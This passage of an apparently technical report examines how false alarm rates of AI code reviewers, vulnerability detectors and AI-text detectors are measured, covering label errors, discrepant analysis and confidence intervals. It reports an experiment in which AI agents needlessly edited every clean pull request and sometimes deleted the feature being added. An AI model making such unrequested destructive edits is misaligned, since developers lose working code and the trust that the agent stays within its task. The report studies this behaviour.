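The error is therefore largest for detectors that best distinguish defective items from clean ones. A detector that flags everything, or flags at random, has equal *r* and *f*, so mislabelled items don't change its observed FPR. The error also matters more when the true FPR is low. With *f* = 0.1% and *r* = 60%, mislabelling 0.5% of the items raises the observed FPR to 0.4%, four times the true rate.

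Labels can be wrong on the defective side as well. If a share *e* of the items labelled defective is actually clean, the observed recall is (1 − *e*)*r* + *ef*. Subtracting the observed FPR gives

observed net score = (1 − *e* − *q*)(*r* − *f*).

Label errors of either kind pull the net score towards zero. This helps to judge the high FPRs on fixed functions reported earlier. Claude Opus 5.5, in Pinzger and colleagues' system, flagged 94% of vulnerable PrimeVul functions and 54% of fixed ones, a net score of 40 points. If 10% of the vulnerable labels and 9% of the clean ones were wrong, the true figures would be about 99% and 50%, for a net score of 49. Hidden defects would then account for only 4 of the 54 points of FPR, so mislabelling can't explain most of those alarms. (The 9% comes from VulSpot, so this is only an illustration.)

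The calculation assumes that the detector finds hidden defects as often as known ones. Hidden defects are probably harder to find, since people have already missed them. If the detector flags them less often than it flags truly clean items, the observed FPR will be too low instead of too high. This can happen when the detector and the labelling procedure miss the same kinds of defects, for example because one language model did both jobs.

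### How accurate commit-derived labels are

Most audits have measured *e*, the error in the "vulnerable" labels, and have often found it to be high. *DiverseVul* (2023) found that 60% of its own vulnerable labels were correct. Ding and colleagues found accuracies between 25% and 60% in data sets that nobody had checked by hand.

The main cause is the assumption that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. Fixes can also include unrelated edits, which PrimeVul's rules try to exclude, and *DiverseVul* lists two other ways the assumption fails. The vulnerability may be spread over several functions, none of which is vulnerable alone, or the fix may require changing a harmless function, such as a caller that now has to pass an extra argument.

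These errors also affect the clean side of a paired test. If the earlier version of a function was harmless, both versions are clean, and a detector that correctly flags neither is scored as having missed the one labelled vulnerable.

The measured accuracy of labels also depends heavily on how auditors define a vulnerable function. Three audits of Devign labels gave accuracies of 24%, 47% and 80%. The 24% is from Ding and colleagues, who examined a repackaged version and concluded that many of its commits did not fix a vulnerability. The 80% is from *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, which counted a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable function. *DiverseVul* counts such callers as clean, so a detector that flagged one would be correct under the 80% audit but raise a false alarm under *DiverseVul*'s.

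Zhang and Chen tested the labels by running the code. They gave all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul to an agent based on Claude Opus 5. For each function, the agent rebuilt the program from before and after the fix, wrote inputs intended to trigger the flaw, and compared the results. It confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%. Another 22.3% remained undecided after the agent tried an attack, and 1.5% could not be tested.

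One commit to the compression library zstd shows the typical error. It changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but in three of them the commit only added debugging messages. The agent triggered a write past the end of a buffer in the fourth function and found no fault in the other three.

Showing that a function is clean takes more evidence than showing that it is vulnerable. One successful attack confirms a vulnerability, but a failed attack may only mean the agent chose the wrong input. Zhang and Chen therefore accepted a correction only if the disputed line had actually run, the monitoring tools could have detected the failure, and the source code showed why the flaw could not occur there. Even then, the function might still have a different flaw.

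Two reviewers who did not know the agent's decisions supported at least 90% of its confirmations and 92% of its corrections in a sample of 581. The agent agreed less often with outside experts, matching an earlier manual audit on 77% of BigVul functions. But two human audits of BigVul also agreed with each other on only 77% of the functions they shared, so no reference standard for this task is close to perfect.

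Zhang and Chen also found direct evidence of problems with the clean labels. After they removed comments and standardised the spacing, 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a clean label, mostly in a different data set. This doesn't mean that 10.5% of clean labels are wrong, because there are far more clean functions than vulnerable ones, and in some conflicts the "vulnerable" label will be the mistake. An evaluator who merges data sets can easily find the functions with conflicting labels and should remove them from the negative set.

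### Ninety Django patches

A code-review experiment from November 2026 shows how much a few wrong labels can change the result. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that AI agents had written to resolve reported issues in Django, a Python web framework. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The model could read the issue, search the project and run its own tests, and it had to accept or reject the patch.

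The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, and all 90 patches pass the tests that the benchmark supplies for their issues. Shen and colleagues labelled 30 patches correct because they also passed SWE-ABS, a set of stronger tests partly written by a language model from the official fix. They labelled the other 60 wrong because those patches failed the stronger tests.

Those tests sometimes check more than the issue asks for, so after collecting the reviews the team rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules. They agreed the rules before rescoring. Language models applied them, each of the three authors checked 30 patches, and the first author decided every proposed change. Eleven labels changed:

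- Eight patches went from wrong to correct. In seven cases, the stronger test required a detail of the official fix that the issue never mentions, such as the name of a helper function. In the eighth, the test itself was broken.
- Three patches went from correct to wrong, because there was an input that the official fix handled and the patch did not. Neither set of tests included that input.

The table shows how many correct patches each model rejected under the original and the corrected labels.

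| Model | Effort | Original labels (30 correct) | Corrected labels (35 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 3 (10%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 4 (13%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 5 (17%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 2 (7%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 4 (13%) | 3 (9%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 6 (20%) | 3 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 2 (7%) | 2 (6%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 6 (20%) | 7 (20%) |
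| Haiku 5.5 | High | 5 (17%) | 4 (11%) |

Under the original labels, Opus seems to raise more false alarms at higher effort only because it catches more real defects. According to the published counts, three of the 30 patches originally labelled correct were defective, so *q* was 10%. Opus rejected one of these three at low effort, two at medium and all three at high. It rejected two of the other 27 at every effort level, so the corrected labels show no rise in false alarms.

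With only 35 correct patches, two rejections are compatible with a true FPR anywhere between about 2% and 19%. At low effort, Opus accepted 33 of the correct patches, 12 of them without any recorded thinking, but it also accepted 6 wrong patches without any recorded thinking. Every review without recorded thinking ended in acceptance, so a low FPR at this setting is weak evidence of careful judgement.

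Under the corrected labels, the nine combinations of model and effort produced 27 false alarms. Shen and colleagues had two Claude models classify the main complaint in each one. They mixed in 27 rejections of wrong patches to hide which rejections were false alarms.

| What the reviewer complained about | False alarms |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the official fix also has | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the issue asks for | 5 |
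| A real defect within what the issue asks for | 1 |
| A defect that does not occur | 1 |
| Could not be verified | 2 |

By this count, 24 of the 27 false alarms described a real problem in the code. They are false alarms only because "correct" here means that the patch does what the issue asks roughly as well as the official fix does. That definition makes sense for a tool that decides whether to merge a patch, but a team looking for any bug would count most of the 24 as useful. No person checked the classification, and the models that made it belong to the same family as the reviewers.

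Many of the remaining labels are also debatable. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failed test checked behaviour that the issue did not require. When Opus was the reviewer, it had rejected 8 of those 32 patches at low effort, 15 at medium and 15 at high. If all 32 counted as correct, its FPR would be 15% at low effort and 25% at medium and high, instead of 6% at all three levels. A person would have to read the 32 issues to determine which figures are closer to the truth.

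### Rechecking only the disagreements

Rechecking only the items on which the tool and the label disagree saves work, but it favours the tool, because an error that both share is never rechecked. Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. A laboratory compares a new test with an established one and uses a third test to settle the cases in which they differ.

A detector that guesses at random can show the effect. Suppose 100 items are labelled clean and 100 defective, with 10 wrong labels in each group, and the detector flags half of each group. An expert who never makes a mistake rechecks only the disagreements, which are the 50 flagged items labelled clean and the 50 unflagged items labelled defective. The expert finds five wrong labels in each set of 50, and all ten corrections turn the detector's errors into correct answers. The other ten wrong labels stay uncorrected because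 the detector's guesses matched them.

| Labels used | Recall | FPR | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Only disagreements rechecked | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Everything rechecked | 50% | 50% | 0 |

*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias usually favours the new test, and Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, agreed with an earlier commentary that the method is inherently biased. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, the measured sensitivity of a test for one cause of pneumonia rose from 91% to 100%, and its specificity from 96% to 100%, after the laboratory retested the disputed specimens by another method. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, since the number of positive specimens rose by three although only two negative ones had been in dispute.

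If only the FPR matters, rechecking just the flagged items can still be better than rechecking none. In the earlier example, with a true FPR of 5% and 10% of the clean labels wrong, the observed FPR was 10.5%. A perfect expert who rechecked only the alarms would bring it down to 4.8%, slightly below the true value. But the expert's mistakes matter more here than usual. If the expert accepted a third of the false alarms as real defects, perhaps because the tool's explanations sounded plausible, the FPR would fall to 3.2%. Dismissing real defects as false alarms would raise the FPR, but a vendor checking its own tool's alarms has little reason to make that mistake.

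Comparing tools makes the problem worse. If a vendor rechecks only its own tool's alarms and scores a competitor against the old labels, every hidden defect the competitor found still counts as a false alarm.

Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 patches to avoid this bias. Even so, by their counts, all 11 corrections moved the label towards the verdict that Opus had given at high effort. Accurate corrections would probably produce a similar pattern, because a good reviewer tends to be right where the label is wrong. A recheck biased towards the reviewer would also produce it. The team already had the verdicts when it changed the labels, and the first author develops a product that uses this kind of reviewer. An independent check would help to show which explanation is right. The team published the results under both sets of labels, so readers can see how much depends on the corrections.

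A simpler safeguard is to investigate the disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* retested disputed samples and reported the findings, but calculated sensitivity and specificity from the original results. Evaluators who want to correct the rates but can't recheck every item can recheck all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. If they sample one agreement in ten, each wrong label found in that sample counts as ten in the corrected rates.

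### What added context does to false alarms

Rechecking the labels doesn't help when a test withholds context, because even a correct label may be impossible to infer from what the reviewer is shown. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, argue that missing context explains much of the poor performance in paired tests. They built CORRECT, a collection of 2,000 vulnerable and patched pairs from 364 projects, and supplied the same surrounding code with both versions in each pair. This surrounding code includes the functions that the target function calls, down to two levels, and the relevant type definitions. It averages about 13,000 tokens, compared with 1,600 for the target function.

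One of their examples is a function called `enl_ipc_get`, which joins pieces of a message. It stored the message's length in a 16-bit number, which overflowed when the message was longer than 64 kilobytes, so the program reserved too little memory. The patch uses a larger type. GPT-4o, given only the patched function, reported that the memory request `erealloc` might fail and return a null pointer. But `erealloc` is the project's own version of the standard function `realloc`, and it stops the program if the request fails. The worry would be reasonable for `realloc` itself. The label "clean" is correct, although nobody could confirm it from the function alone.

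Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. When the models saw only the function and were scored in the ordinary way, nearly all had a precision between 50% and 55%, about what guessing gives on balanced pairs. With context and a new way of scoring, the two largest models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, had a precision close to 80%. R1's accuracy was 67%, which, together with its precision, implies a recall of about 45% and an FPR of about 11% on patched functions. That FPR is far below most of those in the paired results reported earlier.

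But the improvement can't all be credited to context, because the scoring changed too. In the new scheme, an alarm on a patched function counts as false only if it concerns the flaw that the patch fixed. If the model reports something else, the evaluator tells it to ignore that and try again, up to four times. This makes sense when the other report may be valid, but a user would still have to read it. On vulnerable functions, the model gets credit only if it identifies the real flaw, which is stricter than usual and lowers recall.

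The prompts also contain hints that a reviewer in ordinary use wouldn't have: the type of flaw to look for, a comment marking the relevant lines, and an instruction to consider only those lines. The 11% is therefore closer to how often a model wrongly rejects a particular repair than to how often it raises any false alarm on repaired code.

In CORRECT, GPT-4o decided whether each explanation matched the known flaw, and it was right in 91 of the 99 cases that the researchers checked. An audit of 50 pairs found 98% label accuracy. Together, these results make CORRECT's verdicts more reliable than those of most earlier data sets. The scoring still resembles a one-sided recheck, because the evaluator can change a false alarm on a patched function into a correct answer after reading the explanation, but it doesn't look for hidden defects in the patched functions that the model passed.

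Some false alarms had causes other than missing context. Li and colleagues read the cases in which V3 and R1 disagreed about a patched function. R1, the model trained to reason at length, was wrong in 21 of them. It failed to identify the patch in two cases. In the other 19 it identified the patch but wrongly classed it as insufficient, six times after first reaching the right answer. These cases exclude every patched function that both models flagged, so the proportions may not hold for all false alarms.

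To isolate the effect of context, an evaluator can run the same model on the same pairs with and without the surrounding code, keeping the prompt and scoring fixed. If adding the surrounding code lowers the FPR while recall holds steady, the original test was probably penalising the model for lacking information. If both drop, the model may simply have become less likely to flag anything.

### Human text polished by AI

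Some items can't be labelled, however carefully they are checked, until somebody defines "clean". Suppose a student chooses a topic, makes an argument and writes the essay, then asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. The chatbot changes a word or two in most sentences, and a detector of AI-written text flags the essay. Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the detector is supposed to find.

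A school that bans all use of AI would call the flag correct, while one that allows help with language but not content would call it false. If a school allows light editing but forbids rewriting, the evaluator needs a rule for telling them apart, such as a limit on the share of words the chatbot may change.

The choice can matter more than the quality of the detector. For example, a test set might contain 700 essays that students wrote without help, 200 that they wrote and then had polished, and 100 that a chatbot wrote for them. The detector might flag 1% of the unaided essays, 30% of the polished ones and 90% of the generated ones.

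| How polished essays count | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| As clean | 7.4% | 90% |
| As AI-written | 1% | 50% |
| Left out of the test | 1% | 90% |

The detector gives the same answers in all three rows. A vendor can report the best figure in each column by leaving out the polished essays, but a school where many students use grammar tools could not learn from those figures how often the detector will flag them. The same problem arises with GPTZero's "mixed" label, which an evaluator may or may not count as a flag.

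Collecting only text written before ChatGPT avoids doubtful labels, but it also excludes essays that people wrote and then polished with a chatbot, which may be the ones students and teachers argue about most. An evaluator can recreate such essays by having a chatbot edit old human-written ones under fixed instructions, for example to correct the spelling and grammar and change nothing else. The evaluator then knows the history of each text and can measure how much the chatbot changed.

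The results should list the flag rate on these essays in a separate row, next to the instructions used to produce the essays. A school can then count the flags as false alarms if it permits light editing, or as correct if it forbids such editing, without repeating the test.

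## What counts as one false alarm in code review

A detector of AI-written text gives one answer per essay, so each answer fits into one cell of the confusion table. A code reviewer, however, may post eight comments on one change and none on the next. The wrong comments are easy to count once somebody has decided which ones are wrong, but calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of clean places where the reviewer rightly posted nothing. Future AGI objected that nobody can count these places. The rate does depend on how a place is defined.

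Suppose a reviewer posts three false comments on a correct pull request, each on an added line in a different file. The pull request adds 158 lines and touches 6 files, the median sizes that *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) reports for 350 pull requests from open-source projects. The reviewer has flagged 1.9% of the added lines, 50% of the files and 100% of the pull requests. All three figures are false positive rates (FPRs), because each is the share of clean items flagged. If an evaluator instead counted each type of bug that could occur on each line as a separate item, the same three comments would give a rate close to zero.

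The whole change is the most useful unit, because developers already submit, review and merge code in whole changes.

Tools can also report different numbers of findings for the same mistake. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) describes a pull request that added a required parameter to a function but did not update four calls to it. Pylint, a free checker for Python, reported all four broken calls, while SonarQube, another free tool, reported one. If the calls had been correct, the same reports would have counted as four false alarms for Pylint and one for SonarQube. Evaluators therefore need to decide before the test whether findings with a common cause count once or several times.

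### Four measures

Evaluators of code reviewers can choose among at least four measures of false alarms:

- **Share of clean changes rejected.** This is the FPR of the reviewer's verdicts. It requires a tool that accepts or rejects each change.
- **Share of clean changes with at least one finding.** This is also an FPR, and it is usually higher, because a reviewer can post a minor comment and still accept the change.
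- **False findings per change.** This is an average count and not a share, so it can be greater than 1.
- **Precision of findings.** This is the share of findings that are correct, and it depends on how common defects are in the test set.

If a test set contains only clean changes, every finding is a false alarm by definition, so nobody has to judge individual comments. "Clean" must then mean free of anything the tool is supposed to report. If a tool also gives advice on style, a sensible style comment on a bug-free change is not obviously a false alarm. The evaluator can either count only the comments that claim a bug or choose changes that need no improvement, which are much harder to find.

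The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two tools. Suppose both review 100 clean changes and 100 defective ones, some with several defects, and an expert judges every finding. Tool A comments on few clean changes but posts eight findings at a time, while Tool B comments on many clean changes but posts one finding on each.

| Count | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean changes rejected | 8 | 3 |
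| Clean changes with at least one finding | 10 | 40 |
| False findings on clean changes | 80 | 40 |
| False findings on defective changes | 40 | 20 |
| Correct findings | 180 | 60 |

These counts give the following results.

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clean changes rejected | 8% | 3% | B |
| Share of clean changes with a finding | 10% | 40% | A |
| False findings per clean change | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |
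| Precision of findings | 60% | 50% | A |

A team that lets the tool block changes would care most about wrongful rejections and prefer tool B. If the main concern is interrupting developers whose code is fine, tool A is better, because it leaves 90% of them alone. The number of false findings per change is closer to a measure of the total time spent reading wrong comments, and tool B is also better on that measure.

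Tool A has the higher precision even though it posts twice as many false findings (120 versus 60), because it also posts three times as many correct ones. A team therefore can't tell from precision alone how many false findings to expect.

### Benchmarks with one known bug per change

Many benchmarks for code review contain no clean changes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts from bugs that developers of open-source Python projects have already fixed. It traces the lines that each fix changed back to the pull request that introduced them, and keeps the bug if all the lines lead to a single pull request. The reviewer under test then sees that pull request, which was written before anyone had noticed the bug. The full set has 584 such cases, and the tests use a subset of 174.

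Pereira and colleagues first measure the known-defect detection rate, the share of pull requests in which at least one comment identifies the known bug. The best of nine systems reached about 33%. This rate is a kind of recall. The data can't be used to calculate an FPR, because every pull request contains a bug and there are no clean changes to count. Comments that don't match the known bug can't be counted as false alarms either, since they acknowledge that a pull request may contain other, unlabelled bugs.

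Suppose a reviewer posts ten comments on one of these pull requests. One identifies the known bug, five describe other real problems and four are wrong. An evaluator who counted every unmatched comment as false would report a precision of 10%, when the true figure is 60%. In general, if every match is correct,

measured precision = true precision × share of the reviewer's correct findings that are on the reference list.

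In this example, one of six correct findings is on the list, and 60% × 1/6 = 10%. The error is largest for a reviewer that finds many real problems beyond the known one, as a good reviewer should.

### Extending the reference list

A longer list of known problems reduces the error. For each of the 350 pull requests, Kumar uses every substantive comment by human reviewers instead of one known bug. But reviewers do not write down everything wrong with the code.

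*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many issues human reviewers' comments leave out. The team took 200 pull requests in ten programming languages and extracted 391 issues from the human reviewers' comments. Six language models then proposed further issues, and 80 experienced engineers checked 2,145 of the generated comments, with at least two engineers checking each one. The final list has 1,505 issues. A reviewer that reported exactly these 1,505 issues would have a precision of only 26% when measured against the original 391.

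Even against the longer list, most reviewers had low precision. The table shows two setups of Claude Sonnet 4.5: an agent that could explore the project, and a setup that saw the changed code without other project context. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, the length of the list and the number of pull requests.

| Setup | Recall | Precision | Comments per pull request | Unmatched comments per pull request |
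|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10.1% | 39.9% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Without additional context | 42.9% | 8.7% | 37 | 34 |

The unmatched share of comments is 60% for the agent and 91% for the other setup, about one and a half times as high. But the other setup produces about thirty times as many unmatched comments per pull request. A developer choosing between the two would probably care more about this second difference, which the published percentages do not show directly.

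The number of unmatched comments is an upper limit on the number of false ones, because the list of issues is incomplete. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that a fully comprehensive list is still very hard to build. All five models they tested had also proposed issues for the list, so it probably covers those models' findings better than a new tool's. Each pull request also had to contain several human comments, at least one of which had led to a code change, so none of the pull requests were clean.

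### Judging the unmatched comments

Another approach is to have a language model judge the comments that match nothing on the list. Kumar uses GPT-5.2 to sort an AI reviewer's comments into three groups. A comment is "confirmed" if a human reviewer raised the same issue, "plausible" if it is factually correct but no human raised it, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code the AI reviewer was not shown. A second labelling of 30 comments, done without seeing GPT-5.2's labels, matched those labels on 25 comments.

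This avoids treating every unlisted problem as a false alarm. But Kumar reports the fabricated share of comments in a column headed "FPR", with values from 19.3% for GPT-4o to 41.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. The denominator is the number of comments, so the figure is a false discovery rate rather than a false positive rate. A reviewer could lower it without making fewer mistakes, by adding correct but trivial comments. If two of its five comments are fabricated, adding five such comments would reduce the rate from 40% to 20%.

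These data also can't be used to calculate an FPR, because Kumar kept only pull requests with at least two substantive human comments. The prompt set each model a target of 4 to 6 issues per pull request. A model that met this target on a clean change would raise 4 to 6 false alarms, so the comment counts are weak evidence of whether it can recognize when no comment is needed.

The result can also depend heavily on which model judges the comments. Pereira and colleagues' second measure is the usefulness rate, the share of comments that either identify the known bug or make another valid point. They gave three judge models the same comments and instructions. The results for GPT-5-mini, reviewing each pull request in a single pass, were as follows.

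| Judge | Useful comments | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.6% | 63.4% |

The share of noise is fourteen times as high with the strictest judge as with the most generous one. For each of the nine systems, GPT-5.4 gave the highest usefulness rate and DeepSeek the lowest, so comparing tools under one judge is safer than relying on any single percentage. The instructions probably raised the rates too, because they limited "noise" to comments that seemed really annoying or unhelpful and counted all others as valid.

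People also find these judgements hard. Three expert developers labelled 60 comments, and pairs of them agreed on only 48% to 75%. One comment, on a Django pull request, warned that some of the new code would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7, if the project still supported them. The warning is technically correct, but its published label is "noise". Whether an evaluator counts it as valid may depend on whether they are judging if the comment is factually correct or if it was worth reading.

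Pereira and colleagues also show why a usefulness rate should be reported with a detection rate. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, had an average usefulness rate of 78.0% according to the judges, but it detected only 8.1% of the known bugs, which developers later had to fix.

### Counting what developers act on

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) scores AI reviewers by what developers did next instead of using a reference list. It collects public pull requests on which an AI reviewer has commented. A language model extracts each suggestion and checks whether the developer later addressed it. An addressed suggestion counts as a true positive and any other suggestion as a false positive. By 2026, the benchmark had covered more than 500,000 merged pull requests with comments from 18 tools. Between 21 March and 20 April, Cubic had the highest precision, at 75.5%.

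This data set is large enough to show how often developers adopt a tool's suggestions and whether an update has changed that. It is less reliable for judging whether the suggestions were correct. A developer may agree with a comment but have no time to act on it, or may fix the problem in a later pull request, and the benchmark counts both cases as false positives. A developer may also follow unnecessary advice.

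To check whether developers' actions are a good signal, experts reviewed 150 of the comments without seeing how the developers had responded, and found that 60.7% identified a real issue. Across 11 tools, the experts' accuracy ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the precision based on developers' actions. That is enough agreement to separate strong tools from weak ones, but the two measures can give different percentages for the same tool. Experts accepted 86% of Cursor's comments, compared with a precision of 71%, and 36% of Qodo's, compared with a precision of 49%. These comparisons use only 7 comments for Cursor and 14 for Qodo.

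The collection method also makes it impossible to calculate an FPR. A pull request enters the data only if the AI reviewer commented on it, so clean changes on which a tool posted nothing are missing. By default, the benchmark also leaves out pull requests with no human comment or commit after the AI review, because more than half show no such activity and nobody can tell whether the developer read the review. Some of these will be clean changes on which the tool raised a false alarm that the developer ignored before merging the code. Removing that filter lowered average precision only from 59.6% to 59.2%, but the data still lacks pull requests on which the tool posted nothing.

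Real tools change places much as tools A and B do. When the combined score gives more weight to precision, Greptile ranks second of 11 tools and CodeRabbit eighth. When it gives more weight to recall, CodeRabbit ranks first and Greptile seventh. Two authors work for Greptile and Augment, which both make tools in the ranking, and most of the others work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark.

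### Five clean pull requests

In a study dated November 2026, Wynter tested an AI agent on 30 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature; 25 contained planted defects, and the other five were intended to be clean. The agent worked on each pull request five times with each of three Claude models. Wynter instructed it to review the changes against the project's conventions and structure, fix any problems they introduced, keep the change minimal, and commit and push the result.

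The table shows the results of each model's 25 runs on the correct pull requests. Runs where the agent changed only tests or comments count as "left alone".

| Model | Left alone | Edited code needlessly | Deleted the feature | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 (64%) | 0 | 7.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 (100%) | 0 | 8.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 (80%) | 5 (20%) | 21.6 |

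With edits and deletions counted as flags, the FPR was 64% for Haiku and 100% for both Sonnet and Fable. These false alarms also do more harm than unnecessary comments, which a developer can ignore. Here the agent had already changed working code, and in five of Fable's runs it removed the feature the pull request was meant to add.

The same agents failed to repair real defects in more than half of their runs. On the defective pull requests, Haiku produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 26% of runs, Sonnet in 46% and Fable in 45%. Yet Sonnet and Fable changed every clean pull request. Many of the planted defects broke project rules that are not visible in the code, so a low repair rate is less surprising than it would be for ordinary bugs.

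Five pull requests are a small sample, even with five runs on each. Some of the code labeled "correct" could also be wrong. Nine free code checkers found nothing on the changed lines, but together they had detected only 8 of the 31 planted defects, so this is weak evidence that the lines were correct. Wynter did not have the final changes audited by someone who didn't know which setup had produced them. Some of the "needless" edits may have been reasonable improvements. The agents also had no tools to compile code or run tests, so they could not check a suspicion before acting on it.

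Two other setups used the same five pull requests. In one, GitHub Copilot reviewed each pull request and the agent then responded to Copilot's comments. Haiku and Sonnet each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs (80%). In the other, the agent received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that knew the projects' rules. CodeAssure reported nothing that needed action, and the agents made no changes to the code in any of the 75 runs. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure.

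### Requests that presuppose a fault

The agents using CodeAssure had different instructions from the agents working alone, so their perfect result doesn't show that the checker made them more restrained. They had to fix the findings that CodeAssure reported, and it reported none. The agents working alone had to review the whole change and fix any problems. Wynter suggests that these agents took the request as a sign that problems existed, and notes that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the findings from the effect of the wording.

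The request to "fix any problems" allows for there being none, but it ended by telling the agent to commit and push, which makes little sense if the agent has changed nothing. An agent that found no problems could give the right answer only by ignoring that last instruction.

Other prompts put more pressure on the model to report bugs. Pereira and colleagues tested Reflexion, a method in which a model revises its own review. For the revision, they told the model that it had probably missed important bugs, that it should keep an issue when in doubt, and that reporting a possible bug is better than missing a real one. They allowed an empty list only if the model was absolutely certain that there were no bugs. For the single-pass review, they asked for an empty list if the model found no issues.

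According to the judges, Reflexion did not fill the reviews with noise. For GPT-5.2, the average detection rate rose from 28.9% to 33.0% and the average usefulness rate from 86.2% to 89.8%. But every pull request in the test contained a bug, so the prompt's assumption was always correct, and the results don't show how the same prompt would affect reviews of clean changes. Reflexion also gives the model another attempt at the review, so the wording may not have caused the improvement.

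Jin and Chen's experiment provides more direct evidence. A fuller prompt made GPT-4o reject far more of the same correct solutions. That prompt also asked the model to repair any faulty code, which may encourage a model to find something to repair, but the fuller prompt differed from the shorter one in other ways too.

A comparison between studies gives much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Sonnet 5.5 rejected only 6% to 9% of the correct Django patches when Shen and colleagues asked it to accept or reject them, but it edited every clean pull request in Wynter's test. The studies used different code, the reviewer in the Django study could run tests, and a reviewer can accept a patch and still find something to change in it. The gap is too large to attribute to the wording alone.

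An evaluator can measure the effect of wording by giving the same model the same clean and defective changes under several requests, for example:

- "Review this change and fix any problems it introduces."
- "Review this change. It may or may not need further work. If it needs none, leave the code as it is."
- "Decide whether to accept or reject this change."

The first two requests allow the same actions, so any difference in their results comes mainly from the wording. The third also changes the task from editing to judging, so its results belong in a separate column. A neutral request is an improvement only if it reduces needless edits to clean changes without reducing repairs to defective ones.

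To measure the FPR that a company's developers will see, the evaluator needs to test the request they normally make, even if it isn't neutral. If they usually ask the tool to find the bugs in their code, testing a neutral request would probably underestimate their false alarms.

### The severity figure for Claude Mythos Preview

Public claims about vulnerability detectors often cite a number that can be mistaken for a low false-alarm rate. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, discusses one such figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed with its severity rating for 89% of them. The essay calls this figure impressive but incomplete, because the public did not know how often the model had flagged correct code.

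The remaining 11% are not necessarily false alarms, because a contractor can accept that a vulnerability is real but rate it medium when the model rated it high. Even if the contractors had judged only whether each vulnerability was real, they would have measured the precision of the reports they saw, which could be much higher than the precision of everything the model flagged.

The figure does not settle much. Suppose the model scans 2 million clean functions, a filter removes all its false alarms, and the 198 remaining reports all describe real vulnerabilities.

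| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms before filtering | 220 | 20,000 |
| False alarms | 22 | 19,802 |
| Precision before filtering | 90% | 1% |
| FPR per clean function | 0.001% | 1% |
| Severity agreement on the 198 reports | 89% | 89% |

The contractors would see the same 198 reports in both cases, but in the second, a person or another system would already have discarded nearly 20,000 false alarms. To calculate the unfiltered FPR, a reader would need to know how many clean functions the model examined and how many of them it flagged before filtering.

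## How many clean items are needed and how to analyse them

The FPR is the number of clean items a system flagged divided by the number it examined. Another sample from the same pool would give a somewhat different FPR, and with few items the difference can be large.

### The interval for one rate

Suppose a detector flags 5 of 100 clean items. The measured FPR is 5%, but a detector with a true FPR of 3% or 9% could easily have produced the same count. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, using a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a share such as the FPR, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *k* alarms among *n* clean items, *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

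[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 5 alarms in 100 items, this gives an interval of 2.2% to 11.2%. The next table shows how the interval narrows as the number of items grows and the measured FPR stays at 5%.

| Clean items | Alarms | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% |
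| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many items.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which relies on the central limit theorem and works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

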